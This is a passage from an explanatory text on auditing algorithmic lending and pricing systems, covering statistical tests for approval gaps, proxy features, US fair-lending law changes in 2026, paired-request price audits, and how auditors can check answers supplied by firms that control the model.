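For these 1,000 applicants, the gap is exactly 15 points. If the auditor treats them as a sample of everyone who might apply, the 95% interval for the gap is

gap ± 1.96 × √[a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m]

where a and b are the two approval rates and n and m are the numbers of people in each group. With 500 people per group, this gives 15 ± 6, or about 9 to 21 points. With the same rates but only 50 people per group, it gives about −4 to 34, so the auditor could not tell whether there was any gap. At these rates, it takes about 80 people per group for the interval to exclude zero.

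The width of the interval depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If group A had 950 applicants and group B had 50, the interval would run from about 2 to 28 points, even though the total would still be 1,000. The ratio needs its own interval. With 500 people in each group, it runs from 0.57 to 0.79, so its upper end is only just below the benchmark.

A wide confidence interval for the difference in approval rates that includes zero is not evidence of equal treatment. Even when the interval is narrow and excludes zero, the difference may be too small to matter much. With 100,000 people per group, approval rates of 45% and 44.5% would differ significantly, but their ratio would be 0.99.

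An auditor who makes many separate comparisons at 95% confidence will also find some apparent gaps by chance, in about one of every 20 comparisons where no real gap exists. *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, describes a framework by Hurlin and colleagues that combines several comparisons into one joint test.

Intervals of this kind don't account for errors in guessing which group people belong to. An auditor who relied on surnames alone would report a gap of 9 ± 6 points, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure.

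### Tracing the gap to features

A feature widens the approval gap only if it differs between the groups and the model uses it. The example lender's groups have the same incomes, and its model ignores group membership, so neither income nor group membership contributes to the gap. Auditors therefore need to measure how well each feature predicts group membership and how much it affects the model's output. According to *Empirical Fairness in Credit Scoring*, methods for detecting proxies have spread from academic papers to official fair-lending examinations.

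SHAP can combine the two results. With all applicants as the baseline, an unflagged postcode adds 5 points to a score and a flagged one subtracts 5. Since 80% of group A and 20% of group B have unflagged postcodes, postcode contributes +3 points on average in A and −3 in B. This 6-point difference accounts for the whole gap between the groups' average scores. Similarly, randomizing postcodes in the earlier test removed the whole approval gap.

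The approval rates in the outcome test establish that a gap exists, but an auditor also needs explanations to tell the lender which feature to justify or change.

Explanations can't replace the outcome test, because the size of the approval gap depends on the applicants as well as the model. If half of each group lived in flagged postcodes, the gap would be zero, but the lender's formula would be the same, and so would every explanation that used all applicants as the reference population. Surrogates are even less reliable, because three short rules that matched this lender's decisions equally often implied gaps of 0, 0 and 30 points.

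Blattner and colleagues tested how well commercial explanation tools work on lending models. The non-profit FinRegLab ran the study with researchers at Stanford's business school. They used credit-bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. Their four main models were a logistic regression, a small neural network, an XGBoost model and a large neural network. The last two used 652 features each. Seven companies, including Fiddler, SolasAI and Zest AI, applied their tools to the models, and the researchers applied open-source tools such as SHAP and LIME.

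Nobody knew the true causes of the models' disparities, so the researchers judged each tool by comparing the features it named with randomly chosen features and with closely correlated ones. In one test, they made the features a tool named equally distributed across the groups and measured how much the disparity fell. In another, they changed those features in a favourable direction.

Some tools passed these tests, and the features they identified accounted for a large part of the disparity. Others identified features that did no better than correlated or even random ones. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for the complex models, which are the ones lenders most need explained, so a poor tool does the most harm there. Good tools gave mostly consistent results once the researchers grouped related features. For example, one tool might identify mortgage payments that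 were 30 days late and another those that were 60 days late, but both features concern mortgage delinquency.

These results show only that a tool can beat a weak alternative, and it may still miss the most important features. The models had also been tested less than a lender's would be, and the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so the companies could not fully use their knowledge of lending. The method is the most useful part for an auditor, because anyone who can query a model can run the same comparison with random and correlated features before relying on a tool.

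### Asking whether the features are justified

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* defines the two kinds of discrimination that US law distinguishes. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. It is always illegal in lending, even without prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Where the law covers disparate impact, a lender can defend the rule by showing that it serves a business need and that no alternative would serve that need while discriminating less.

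Auditors often start by comparing applicants from different groups who are otherwise similar. Among applicants with a high income and a short history, the example lender approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. For every other combination of income and history, the two groups have equal approval rates. If the auditor also compares only people with the same type of postcode, the gap disappears. This doesn't clear the lender, because an auditor who controls for postcode is assuming that it is a legitimate reason for refusal, and the audit is supposed to test whether it is.

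A better test is whether flagged postcodes predict default among people with the same income and history. If repayment depends only on credit history, as supposed earlier, the postcodes don't predict default and the penalty is unjustified. But the lender couldn't prove this from its own recent loans, because it refuses everyone with a high income, a short history and a flagged postcode, and so has no record of how they would have repaid. It would need older loans, another lender's data or a trial in which it approved some of these applicants.

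If the trial showed that people in flagged postcodes do default more often, the lender would have an argument for using postcode. The auditor should still ask whether information about the applicants themselves, such as records of rent payments or steady employment, would predict default as well as postcode does. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that such records can also act as proxies when used in underwriting, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A lender that replaces postcode with them should therefore measure the gap again.

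### Searching for a fairer model

The obvious remedy is to remove the feature that causes the gap. Without the postcode penalty, the example lender would approve everyone with a high income, which is 50% of each group. The table compares this with other options, under the same assumption about who repays.

| Model | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
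| Current formula | 45% | 30% | 15 | 62.5% |
| No postcode penalty | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| No postcode penalty, cutoff raised to 60 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 75% |
| Long history only | 50% | 50% | 0 | 100% |

Removing the penalty closes the gap but makes the decisions less accurate, because the lender would approve another 125 people who would default. The lender can close the gap without losing accuracy, though, because two other models have no gap and are more accurate than the current one. These two models differ in how many people get loans, and the third model closes the gap by refusing more people in both groups. The lender and the auditor should therefore compare approval rates as well.

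The evaluation by FinRegLab and Stanford found something similar with real data. Companies recommended fairer versions of the models, and two of the recommendations were to drop the features that the tools had identified as the main drivers of disparity. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), an earlier workshop paper on the study, reports that this didn't make the models significantly fairer and substantially reduced their accuracy. A likely reason is that with hundreds of correlated features, a retrained model can recover much of the missing information from the others.

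Automated searches worked much better. The researchers built one that trains a model to minimise

prediction error + λ × difference between the groups' scores

where λ sets how much weight fairness gets. Training the model with several values of λ produces a range of options, from the most accurate to the most equal. Another method added adversarial debiasing, in which a second model tries to guess each applicant's group from the first model's output, and the first model learns to make this difficult. A third searched combinations of features and settings without using group at all, so that a separate compliance team could compare the resulting models. These methods also worked well on new applicants, but no single one was best for every model and measure.

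In the 2026 comparison of models for a southern European lender, Alcarva found that all three types of model disadvantaged a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group, even though none of the original models used sensitive characteristics. Alcarva also found that making the models fairer reduced their accuracy only slightly.

| Model | AUC | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
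| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The debiased model was fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression, but less accurate than the neural network. Another method, reweighing, gives some records more influence so that group and outcome are no longer related in the training data. It raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. The logistic regression also had an equal-opportunity difference of −0.165, so it disadvantaged even good borrowers in the marginalised group.

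The two studies found different effects of model complexity on disparity. At the southern European lender, the neural network was more accurate but widened the disparity. In the FinRegLab evaluation, complex models were generally more accurate and had smaller disparities. A lender therefore can't assume that a simpler model will be fairer or that a more accurate one will be less fair, and has to measure accuracy and disparity on its own applicants.

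Many of these methods use group membership during training, even if the finished model does not take it as an input. The companies in the FinRegLab study disagreed about whether US law permits this. The alternative is to generate many models without using group membership and then choose one partly by its effect on the groups, but group membership still influences that choice.

### How US law changed in 2026

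For almost 50 years, the search for a less discriminatory model had a clear basis in federal credit law. Regulation B referred to an "effects test" that the Supreme Court had developed in employment cases. Under this test, a neutral practice could be illegal because of its effects, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet by less harmful means.

On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that removed the effects test. It took effect on 21 July, according to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The regulation now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the test. Using a neutral feature can still break the rules if the feature works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it intending to favour or harm a protected group.

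The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* sets out the Bureau's reasons for the rule. The Bureau finds nothing about effects in the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race. It argues that earlier regulators relied on legislative history instead of the text. It also sees a constitutional problem, because liability for effects could push lenders to balance outcomes by race.

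The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy organisation, argues the opposite in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Congress modelled the Act on the Supreme Court's approach in employment cases, and later amended it several times without rejecting the effects test. Regulators from both parties had accepted the test for decades. In 2015, the Supreme Court also allowed disparate-impact claims under a similar law, the Fair Housing Act.

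Whether the credit law covers disparate impact depends largely on how similar it is to the Fair Housing Act. The Court held in 2015 that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact if their text refers to the consequences of actions and such coverage fits their purpose. The Fair Housing Act bans conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which describes a consequence. The Bureau's strongest argument is that the credit law has no such phrase. The Bureau's opponents have stronger evidence from the law's history and purpose.

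Courts will have to decide whether the Bureau's reading of the Act is right, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling they need not defer to it. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau didn't respond properly to comments on its proposal. More than 60,000 people and organisations had commented, and 21 state attorneys general opposed the proposed changes to the effects test and to the rules on discouraging applicants. The lawsuit didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is heard. Borrowers can still argue in their own cases that the Act covers disparate impact.

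For the example lender, the result now depends on the type of loan and the borrower's state. If it makes unsecured personal loans, a 15-point gap no longer breaks Regulation B by itself. An auditor would need evidence of why the lender flagged those postcodes. Internal messages or records of how staff drew up the list would be more useful for this than an explanation of the model, which can't reveal a person's intention.

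The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. In January 2026, the US housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but that would not undo the Supreme Court decision allowing these claims. State laws may cover other loans. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. On the day the federal rule appeared, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there.

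Massachusetts had already applied its law to an underwriting model in July 2025, when its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that one of Earnest's models put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had failed to test its models for such effects. The settlement required Earnest to set up fair-lending tests and controls for its models. It sets no precedent, because no court ruled on the allegations. Like a flagged postcode, a college's default rate describes other people, so two applicants with identical finances could get different decisions because of where they had studied.

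## Auditing algorithmic prices from the outside

Prices are harder to audit than lending decisions. An auditor who tests a lender for discrimination usually has a fixed file of past decisions, but an online shop can change a price between two visits, and each customer normally sees only their own price. Two customers may also cost the seller different amounts to serve, which can justify a price difference. Outsiders seldom know which features the seller uses. They therefore create their own data by requesting prices for pairs of almost identical customers.

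### Why average prices can mislead

Suppose the example lender also sets interest rates, with the formula

rate in percent = 20 − score / 10

Approved applicants score 50, 70 or 80, so they pay rates of 15%, 13% or 12%. The 10-point penalty for a flagged postcode adds 1 percentage point to the rate. Yet group B, where most people live in flagged postcodes, pays less on average than group A.

| Comparison | Difference in rate |
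|---|---|
| All borrowers, B compared with A | −0.3 points |
| Borrowers with a long history, B compared with A | +0.6 points |
| Same borrower with a long history, flagged postcode compared with unflagged | +1 point |
| Same borrower, group B compared with group A | 0 points |

The first figure is negative because the lender charges the highest rate to applicants with a short history and refuses most of those in group B. People with a short history make up 44% of borrowers in group A and 17% in group B. An outsider who saw only the averages would conclude that group B gets cheaper loans.

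The last two rows come from paired requests, which differ in only one feature. For an applicant with high income and a short history, one request gets an offer at 15% and the other is refused. The auditor should record the refusal as a result, because dropping pairs with a missing price would hide the postcode's most serious effect.

### Paired requests and control pairs

A paired-request audit has six steps:

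1. Choose a customer profile and one attribute to change.
2. Request both prices at the same moment and from the same place, so that changes in stock, demand or location affect both.
3. Send an exact copy of one request. The two identical requests form a control pair, and any difference between their prices is noise.
4. Repeat this for many profiles in random order.
5. Compare the price differences in the test pairs with those in the control pairs.
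6. Fit a surrogate to the collected prices or estimate each feature's influence on them.

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues studied 16 shopping and travel sites in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), using simultaneous requests and controls. They point out that identical searches can return different results because a shop has just updated its stock or two of its data centres hold inconsistent data. An auditor therefore cannot attribute any single price difference to personalisation, and can only show that differences are more common, or larger, in test pairs than in control pairs.

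If the example lender randomly adds or subtracts half a point on every quote, half of all control pairs will differ by a full point in either direction. A single test pair that differs by one point is therefore weak evidence that the postcode affects the quote. With 50 test pairs, the average difference would be 1 point, give or take about 0.2, while the average for control pairs would be close to zero.

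Repeating requests from the same two accounts may not remove this noise. If a shop assigns each account to a price group and keeps it there, two accounts in different groups will get different prices every time, as if the shop had set prices by profile. The auditor therefore needs several new accounts for each profile.

In the sixth step, the auditor fits a simple formula to the prices. For borrowers with high income, the lender's rates without the random changes fit

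rate in percent = 15 − 3H + Z

This surrogate reproduces all three rates and gives the size of each effect. But it also predicts a 16% rate for the refused applicant in the example, who cannot get a loan at any price. Price surrogates describe only the customers who received an offer, so the auditor should model refusals separately.

A difference can come from cost, a random experiment or a personal profile, and different evidence points to each.

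| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The difference follows something that changes the seller's costs, such as delivery distance or past claims | It remains when those things are equal, or competitors manage without it |
| Random experiment | Control pairs with new accounts differ as much as test pairs, and no personal feature predicts the price | Changing one attribute shifts prices in the same direction again and again |
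| Personal profile | Test pairs differ more than control pairs, across many accounts | The difference disappears when each profile has many accounts |

### Price differences from random experiments

Hannak and colleagues found that Expedia and Hotels.com divided users into groups and listed more expensive hotels higher for some groups. This practice, called steering, changes the order of products but not their prices, so comparing prices for the same hotel would have missed it. Expedia confirmed the experiments, according to Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014).

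A larger dispute about price experiments concerned the US grocery service Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) reports a test that the think tank ran with Consumer Reports and the journalism group More Perfect Union. In September 2025, volunteers assigned to the same store put the same 18–20 items into their carts at the same time. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 provided usable records, covering five stores.

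Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. At a Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79. When an item had several prices, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

Cost is an unlikely explanation because the items, store and time were the same and the volunteers weren't paying for delivery to their homes. One group shopped from a single conference room, so location could not explain its differences. The researchers could not distinguish the two remaining causes using the price gap alone, so they fitted regressions, a simple kind of surrogate, to see whether age, race, gender, income or past use of Instacart predicted the prices. None had a meaningful effect.

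This result fits Instacart's statement that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal data in them. Shoppers also fell into groups that saw the same price for every item, as they would in a planned experiment. One store in Minnesota had seven such groups. But an average of 39 shoppers per store is too few to detect small effects, and the team did not collect shopping history for the Safeway tests. Prices could also have depended on something the researchers never measured, such as browsing. A stronger test would have one person open several new accounts. If prices varied as much across those accounts as they do between different people, personal profiles would be an unlikely cause.

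Groundwork Collaborative's best-known figure, an extra cost of about $1,200 a year for a household of four, is less certain. It applies the 7% spread to a year of groceries, so it compares a household that always gets the highest total with one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random for short periods, most households would get a mix of high and low totals.

The test also found that shoppers could see different discounts on the same item at the same price. All shoppers at one store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. Instacart said that brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts, so an auditor should record original prices and offers as well as the prices charged.

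Instacart ended the price tests on 22 December 2025 (Associated Press, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

### Price differences from personal details

Hannak and colleagues began their study with real customers, recruiting 300 people to run searches in their own browsers. For each search, a program sent two identical requests from browsers with no history. In one case, a participant saw a hotel room for $633 while both of the history-free browsers received a price of $565. The researchers found some form of personalisation on nine of the 16 sites but could not tell what caused it, because the participants differed from the history-free browsers in too many ways.

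They then created accounts that differed in only one respect, such as browser, login or past purchases. Cheaptickets and Orbitz offered lower hotel prices to people who had logged in, but most of the other tests found no effect. The second experiment thus identified a feature that caused some of the price differences the first had only measured.

Auditors of Italian car insurance have a longer list of features, because drivers must enter their details to get a quote. EU law forbids insurers from using gender to set premiums, and in 2014 the Italian insurance regulator asked companies to stop using country of birth. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance* (2021), Fabris, Mishler and colleagues tested whether prices still depended on either factor. In July 2020, they entered 2,160 driver profiles into a popular comparison website and collected 19,608 quotes from nine companies.

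They sent the requests in blocks of 12, covering six birthplaces and both genders with everything else equal. The requests within each block ran in random order, and each block was meant to end with a repeat of its first request. Because of a design mistake, only the last 71 of the 180 blocks had this control. The table compares the average of the five cheapest quotes.

| Change to the profile | Median difference | Pairs within €5 of each other |
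|---|---|---|
| Born in Ghana instead of Milan | +€84 | 5% |
| Born in Laos instead of Milan | +€78 | 6% |
| Born in Naples instead of Milan | +€53 | 6% |
| Woman instead of man | €0 | 39% |
| No change (control pair) | €0 | 89% |

The row for gender shows why auditors should not rely on averages. Women and men paid about the same overall, but changing the driver's gender moved the price by more than €5 in 61% of pairs, compared with 11% of control pairs. Some changes favoured women and others favoured men, so they cancelled out, as opposite effects do in a partial dependence plot.

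Some of the largest gender differences came from missing offers. Fabris and colleagues examined the 5% of pairs in which the cheapest quote most favoured men. In 84% of these, the company with the man's cheapest quote did not appear on the woman's results page. Age also affected the number of offers shown, with 18-year-olds seeing an average of 7.1 quotes and 32-year-olds seeing 9.8.

Insurers could argue that birthplace predicts the cost of claims, and one company had earlier told Italy's anti-discrimination office that it used birthplace to indicate where a driver had obtained a licence. That cannot explain the surcharge for people born in Naples, who would normally learn to drive under the same rules as people born in Milan. For drivers born in Laos, no insurer could estimate the risk from its own claims, because only 69 Laotian citizens lived in Italy. Four of the nine companies appeared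 to use neither birthplace nor gender, so insurers can evidently do business without them.

The researchers collected 288 more quotes directly from one insurer to check that the website was not causing the patterns. The same patterns appeared, with surcharges of up to about €1,000 for drivers born in Ghana or Laos.

Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 requests. This time, the two prices in 98% of control pairs were within €5 of each other. Compared with drivers born in Milan, the median surcharge was €252 for drivers born in Morocco, €128 for those born in China and €113 for those born in Naples. The two audits used different profiles and companies, so the higher Naples figure in the second audit does not mean that any insurer raised its surcharge.

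Drivers living in Naples also paid a median of €278 more than those living in Milan. Rondina and colleagues question whether risk justifies the difference, because Milan had more accidents and a higher rate of road deaths. But neither figure measures what insurers pay out in claims, which an auditor would need to know to test a defence based on cost. Rondina and colleagues also suggest that education may affect prices because it is a proxy for age. But the drivers in each pair were the same age, so a difference in age can't explain why those without qualifications got higher quotes.

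### Using customers' or workers' own records

Some prices are hard to test with invented customers. Uber, for example, sets both a passenger's fare and a driver's pay, and drivers can't see the fare. But people in the UK have a legal right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) pooled this data from 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

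Uber used to calculate UK fares from distance and time and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which the fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Uber said that its share had remained stable, and the mean across trips supports this, since drivers still received 75% of the fare. But drivers' median share fell to 71%, and Uber kept a larger share of more expensive trips.

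To see why that pattern matters, suppose a driver receives 90% of a £10 fare and 60% of a £30 fare. The driver's average share per trip is 75%, but the driver gets only £27 of the £40 passengers paid, or 67.5%. In the drivers' data, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 after the change.

Binns and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict pay from more than 60 features of each trip. They scored the models by R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on trips from 2023. Models trained and tested on trips from after the change again scored well, with 0.89 for 2024. The researchers concluded that pay still followed a pattern, but a different one from the pattern drivers had learned.

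Other results in the same analysis make this conclusion doubtful. Models trained on data from 2017 and 2019 both scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. They should have failed if dynamic pricing had made the old patterns useless. Part of the break may come from Uber's records, because the passenger fare field had a different meaning between February 2022 and early 2023. The finding about shares is more reliable because it relies only on recorded fares and payments, which the researchers matched by time.

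Average hourly pay for the Uber drivers in the study, including waiting time and adjusted for inflation, fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. The study could not isolate the cause, because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers had volunteered, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers.

### Laws on personalised prices

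Regulators can demand records that outsiders can't get. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered eight companies to provide information about surveillance pricing, the practice of setting prices for individuals using data about them. According to Groundwork Collaborative, a preliminary report found that intermediaries could use detailed personal data to set different prices, but the Trump administration shelved the investigation. Because the finding concerns what the technology could do, an auditor would still need prices from real sales or paired requests to show that customers paid different prices because of their data.

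Under New York law, businesses that use personal data to set prices have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", in capitals, since 10 November 2025. Personal data includes anything that could reasonably identify a consumer or device, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $1,000, according to Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York* reports that a federal judge dismissed a retailers' challenge to the law. The law exempts insurers and other financial firms, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025), so it would not cover the example lender's interest rates.

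The notice can help an auditor decide which shops to test, but the auditor can't tell from it which data the shop used or whether that data raised the price. The cause of a price difference also matters legally, because a seller must give the notice only if it used personal data. In January 2026, the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart about the reported price differences and questioned whether its disclosures were clear enough, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*.

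Several lawmakers have since moved from disclosure to bans. Maryland and Connecticut passed laws against personalised pricing earlier in 2026, and New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act in June. The governor has until the end of December to act on it (Godoy, 2026, *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*). In November, New York City's council approved a ban, the second by a US city (Law360, *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*).

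The state bill would still allow loyalty discounts, reduced prices for groups such as teachers, and prices that change automatically for everyone. ArentFox Schiff's *One Price Fits All* reports that the bill also excludes ride fares calculated only from distance and duration, which is similar to how Uber set its UK fares before 2023. Fines would start at up to $5,000 and rise to $20,000 for each later violation, or the profit from the violation if that is greater. An investigator enforcing such a law would need to request prices for different people simultaneously, to separate differences between people from changes over time, which the law permits.

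Eight plaintiffs are suing Delta Air Lines over this kind of pricing. They allege that it sends customers' data to two technology companies, Sabre and Fetcherr, whose systems help set individual fares, although its privacy policy promises the lowest applicable published fare. Delta told Gizmodo that it has "zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing" (Novak, 2026, *Delta Air Lines Sued Over Alleged AI Surveillance Pricing*). No court has ruled on the allegations. Hannak and colleagues cite an earlier study that looked for price discrimination on 25 airlines' websites and found none, but that study is more than a decade old. A new test would need simultaneous requests for the same flight and fare class, with control pairs, because fares can change whenever someone else buys a seat.

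## Auditing when the firm controls the model and the answers

An auditor who requests prices as an ordinary customer gets the same answers as other customers, but in an audit of a lending model, the lender usually runs the model and reports the results. A firm can supply explanations or audit answers that do not reflect the model it uses. This can also happen by accident. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites mistakes in data that Facebook gave researchers, which undermined published work. Whether the mismatch is deliberate or accidental, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the firm.

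| What the auditor has | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and decisions for a sample of applicants | Whether the explanations fit the decisions, if each covers enough people | How the model treats combinations missing from the sample |
| Answers to the auditor's own queries | How the answers vary with each feature and between groups | Whether the answers come from the model in use |
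| Queries and independent records of real decisions | Whether the answers match real decisions, with a known chance of missing a mismatch | Why the firm built the model this way |
| The model, its data and documents, and real decisions | The exact calculation and how the firm developed it | Whether the law allows it |

### Explanations alone

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who sees only the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. Refused applicants who pooled their letters would have even less information. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule plus a region, the set of people it covers. The auditor checks each rule against the decisions for everyone in the sample who falls within its region.

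Suppose the example lender explains a refusal with the rule "short history, so refuse". In a sample of 100 decisions, the rule would cover about 50 people, and the lender would have approved 12 or 13 of them. The auditor could easily see that the rule is incomplete.

Narrow explanations are much harder to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of people covered by the narrowest explanation. If a rule covers 1% of applicants, an auditor needs about 2,500 decisions to find 25 that the rule covers. In one of their artificial examples with d features, a linear explanation is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, which is less than one person in a billion when there are 20 features.

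Anchors for tables with few features can still be checked, and the proofs don't cover SHAP, which has no clear region. Passing the check is also only a minimum requirement. The example lender's letters can all be true and still leave out postcode, so comparing them with its decisions would not expose the omission. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that when a model is complex, groups of users cannot verify its explanations and an auditor needs more access to it.

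### Queries, with and without explanations

An auditor can find out whether the model uses a feature by submitting pairs of queries that differ only in that feature. Postcode affects a quarter of the example lender's decisions, so 11 random pairs have a 96% chance of revealing the effect. If only 1% of pairs showed an effect, the auditor would need 299 pairs for a 95% chance.

Truthful explanations can make this search much shorter. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that a single counterfactual is enough to audit a linear classifier with continuous features. The counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different decision. It differs from the original input in proportion to each feature's weight, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero. They also tested decision trees, using the path that a record follows through the tree as the explanation. For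 a 1,030-node tree trained on credit default data, their method needed an average of 54 queries to find that the tree used sex as a feature, compared with 905 for random testing.

The single-query result does not apply to the example lender, whose features each have only two values. If the lender gave only a long history as the counterfactual for the example refusal, the auditor would learn nothing about postcode.

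The savings may also disappear if the auditor has to verify the explanations. To check the stated precision of an anchor, the auditor queries n people it covers and compares the result with the firm's figure:

probability that the estimate is off by Δ or more ≤ 2 × exp(−2Δ²n)

Getting within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 queries. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend plain pair tests if the firm is likely to lie. For a counterfactual, one query shows whether the decision changes, but checking that no closer input would change it can be very hard. If every answer and explanation comes from a different model, an auditor cannot detect this from queries alone.

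### Whether explanations help when interests conflict

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative from adversarial uses of explanations. Developers who debug their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that refuses a loan has no incentive to give the applicant evidence of discrimination. Their argument has three steps:

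1. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so many explanations are defensible. On German credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person.
2. The firm can choose the explanation that suits it, and an outsider has no standard for proving that choice wrong.
3. An examiner must query the model to check even whether an explanation is connected to it. But an examiner with queries can test for discrimination directly and no longer needs the firm's explanations.

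They add that disclosing the source code and training data would not remove the firm's discretion, because the firm still chose the data, the type of model and its settings. If society will not allow that discretion, they see no option except to forbid black-box models. They also acknowledge that they knew of no research on whether transparent models work better when interests conflict.

The third step is persuasive for examiners but doesn't apply to most applicants, who receive one letter and can't query the model. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) describes some explanations as "windows" without which people cannot contest a decision. In its example, an applicant learns that the lender's rules count parental leave as a break in employment, and can object that this is biased against people who take it. An attribution that named only "breaks in employment" would give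 the applicant a weaker argument.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) presents a different reply, from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. She accepts that simplified explanations may be somewhat inaccurate but argues they can still help people represent their own interests, provided the requirements are stricter when more is at stake. This answers the objection that explanations are approximate, but it does less to answer the second step, because a firm's choice of explanation may favour the firm in ways that simplification alone would not.

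Explanations can also give an examiner specific claims to test. Letter 3, for example, names two changes that would each have led to a loan, and the examiner can check both with two queries. Examiners should still design their own tests, since a firm is unlikely to volunteer an explanation that exposes a problem.

### Access to the model itself

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an informative audit requires, at minimum, the ability to query the model. They say the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the queries reach the system that customers use.

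Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. A limited number of queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule out others. Auditors also can't tell from queries whether an answer comes from the model or from a filter around it. With access to the internals, they can search for failures more efficiently and study how the model produces them. Most of the evidence concerns image and language models, so the benefit may be smaller for a lender's model that uses tabular data.

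For a lending audit, the more useful part of their proposal is "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documents and internal test results. These records might show why the example lender flagged certain postcodes, a reason that no query could reveal.

Firms worry that this access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection:

- **Technical.** Auditors run their tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model. Designing one that is both flexible and secure remains an open problem.
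- **Physical.** Auditors work in a secure room at the firm, as nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit. This is expensive.
- **Legal.** Contracts and professional rules punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

They also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had, since readers can't interpret the results without knowing this.

An auditor who receives a model still has to confirm that it is the one in use. Suppose the lender gives the auditor a formula with no postcode term. This formula gives the applicant in the example refusal 50 points, which means approval, so the refusal letter alone shows that the lender used something else. Without that letter, an auditor who checked 20 randomly chosen real decisions would have a 93% chance of finding at least one that the formula contradicts.

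### Checking answers against real decisions

The same idea works when the auditor has only the firm's answers. Some of the queries repeat cases for which the auditor already knows the real decision, for example because applicants have shared their letters. Godinot and colleagues give the probability of finding at least one altered answer as

detection probability = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where m of the n answers differ from the real ones, k is the number of independently verified answers, and q is the chance that the firm can't tell a verified case from the others. If the firm has altered 2% of the answers at random and can't recognise any verified case, then q = 1 and

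- 50 verified answers give 1 − 0.98^50 = 64%
- 150 verified answers give 1 − 0.98^150 = 95%

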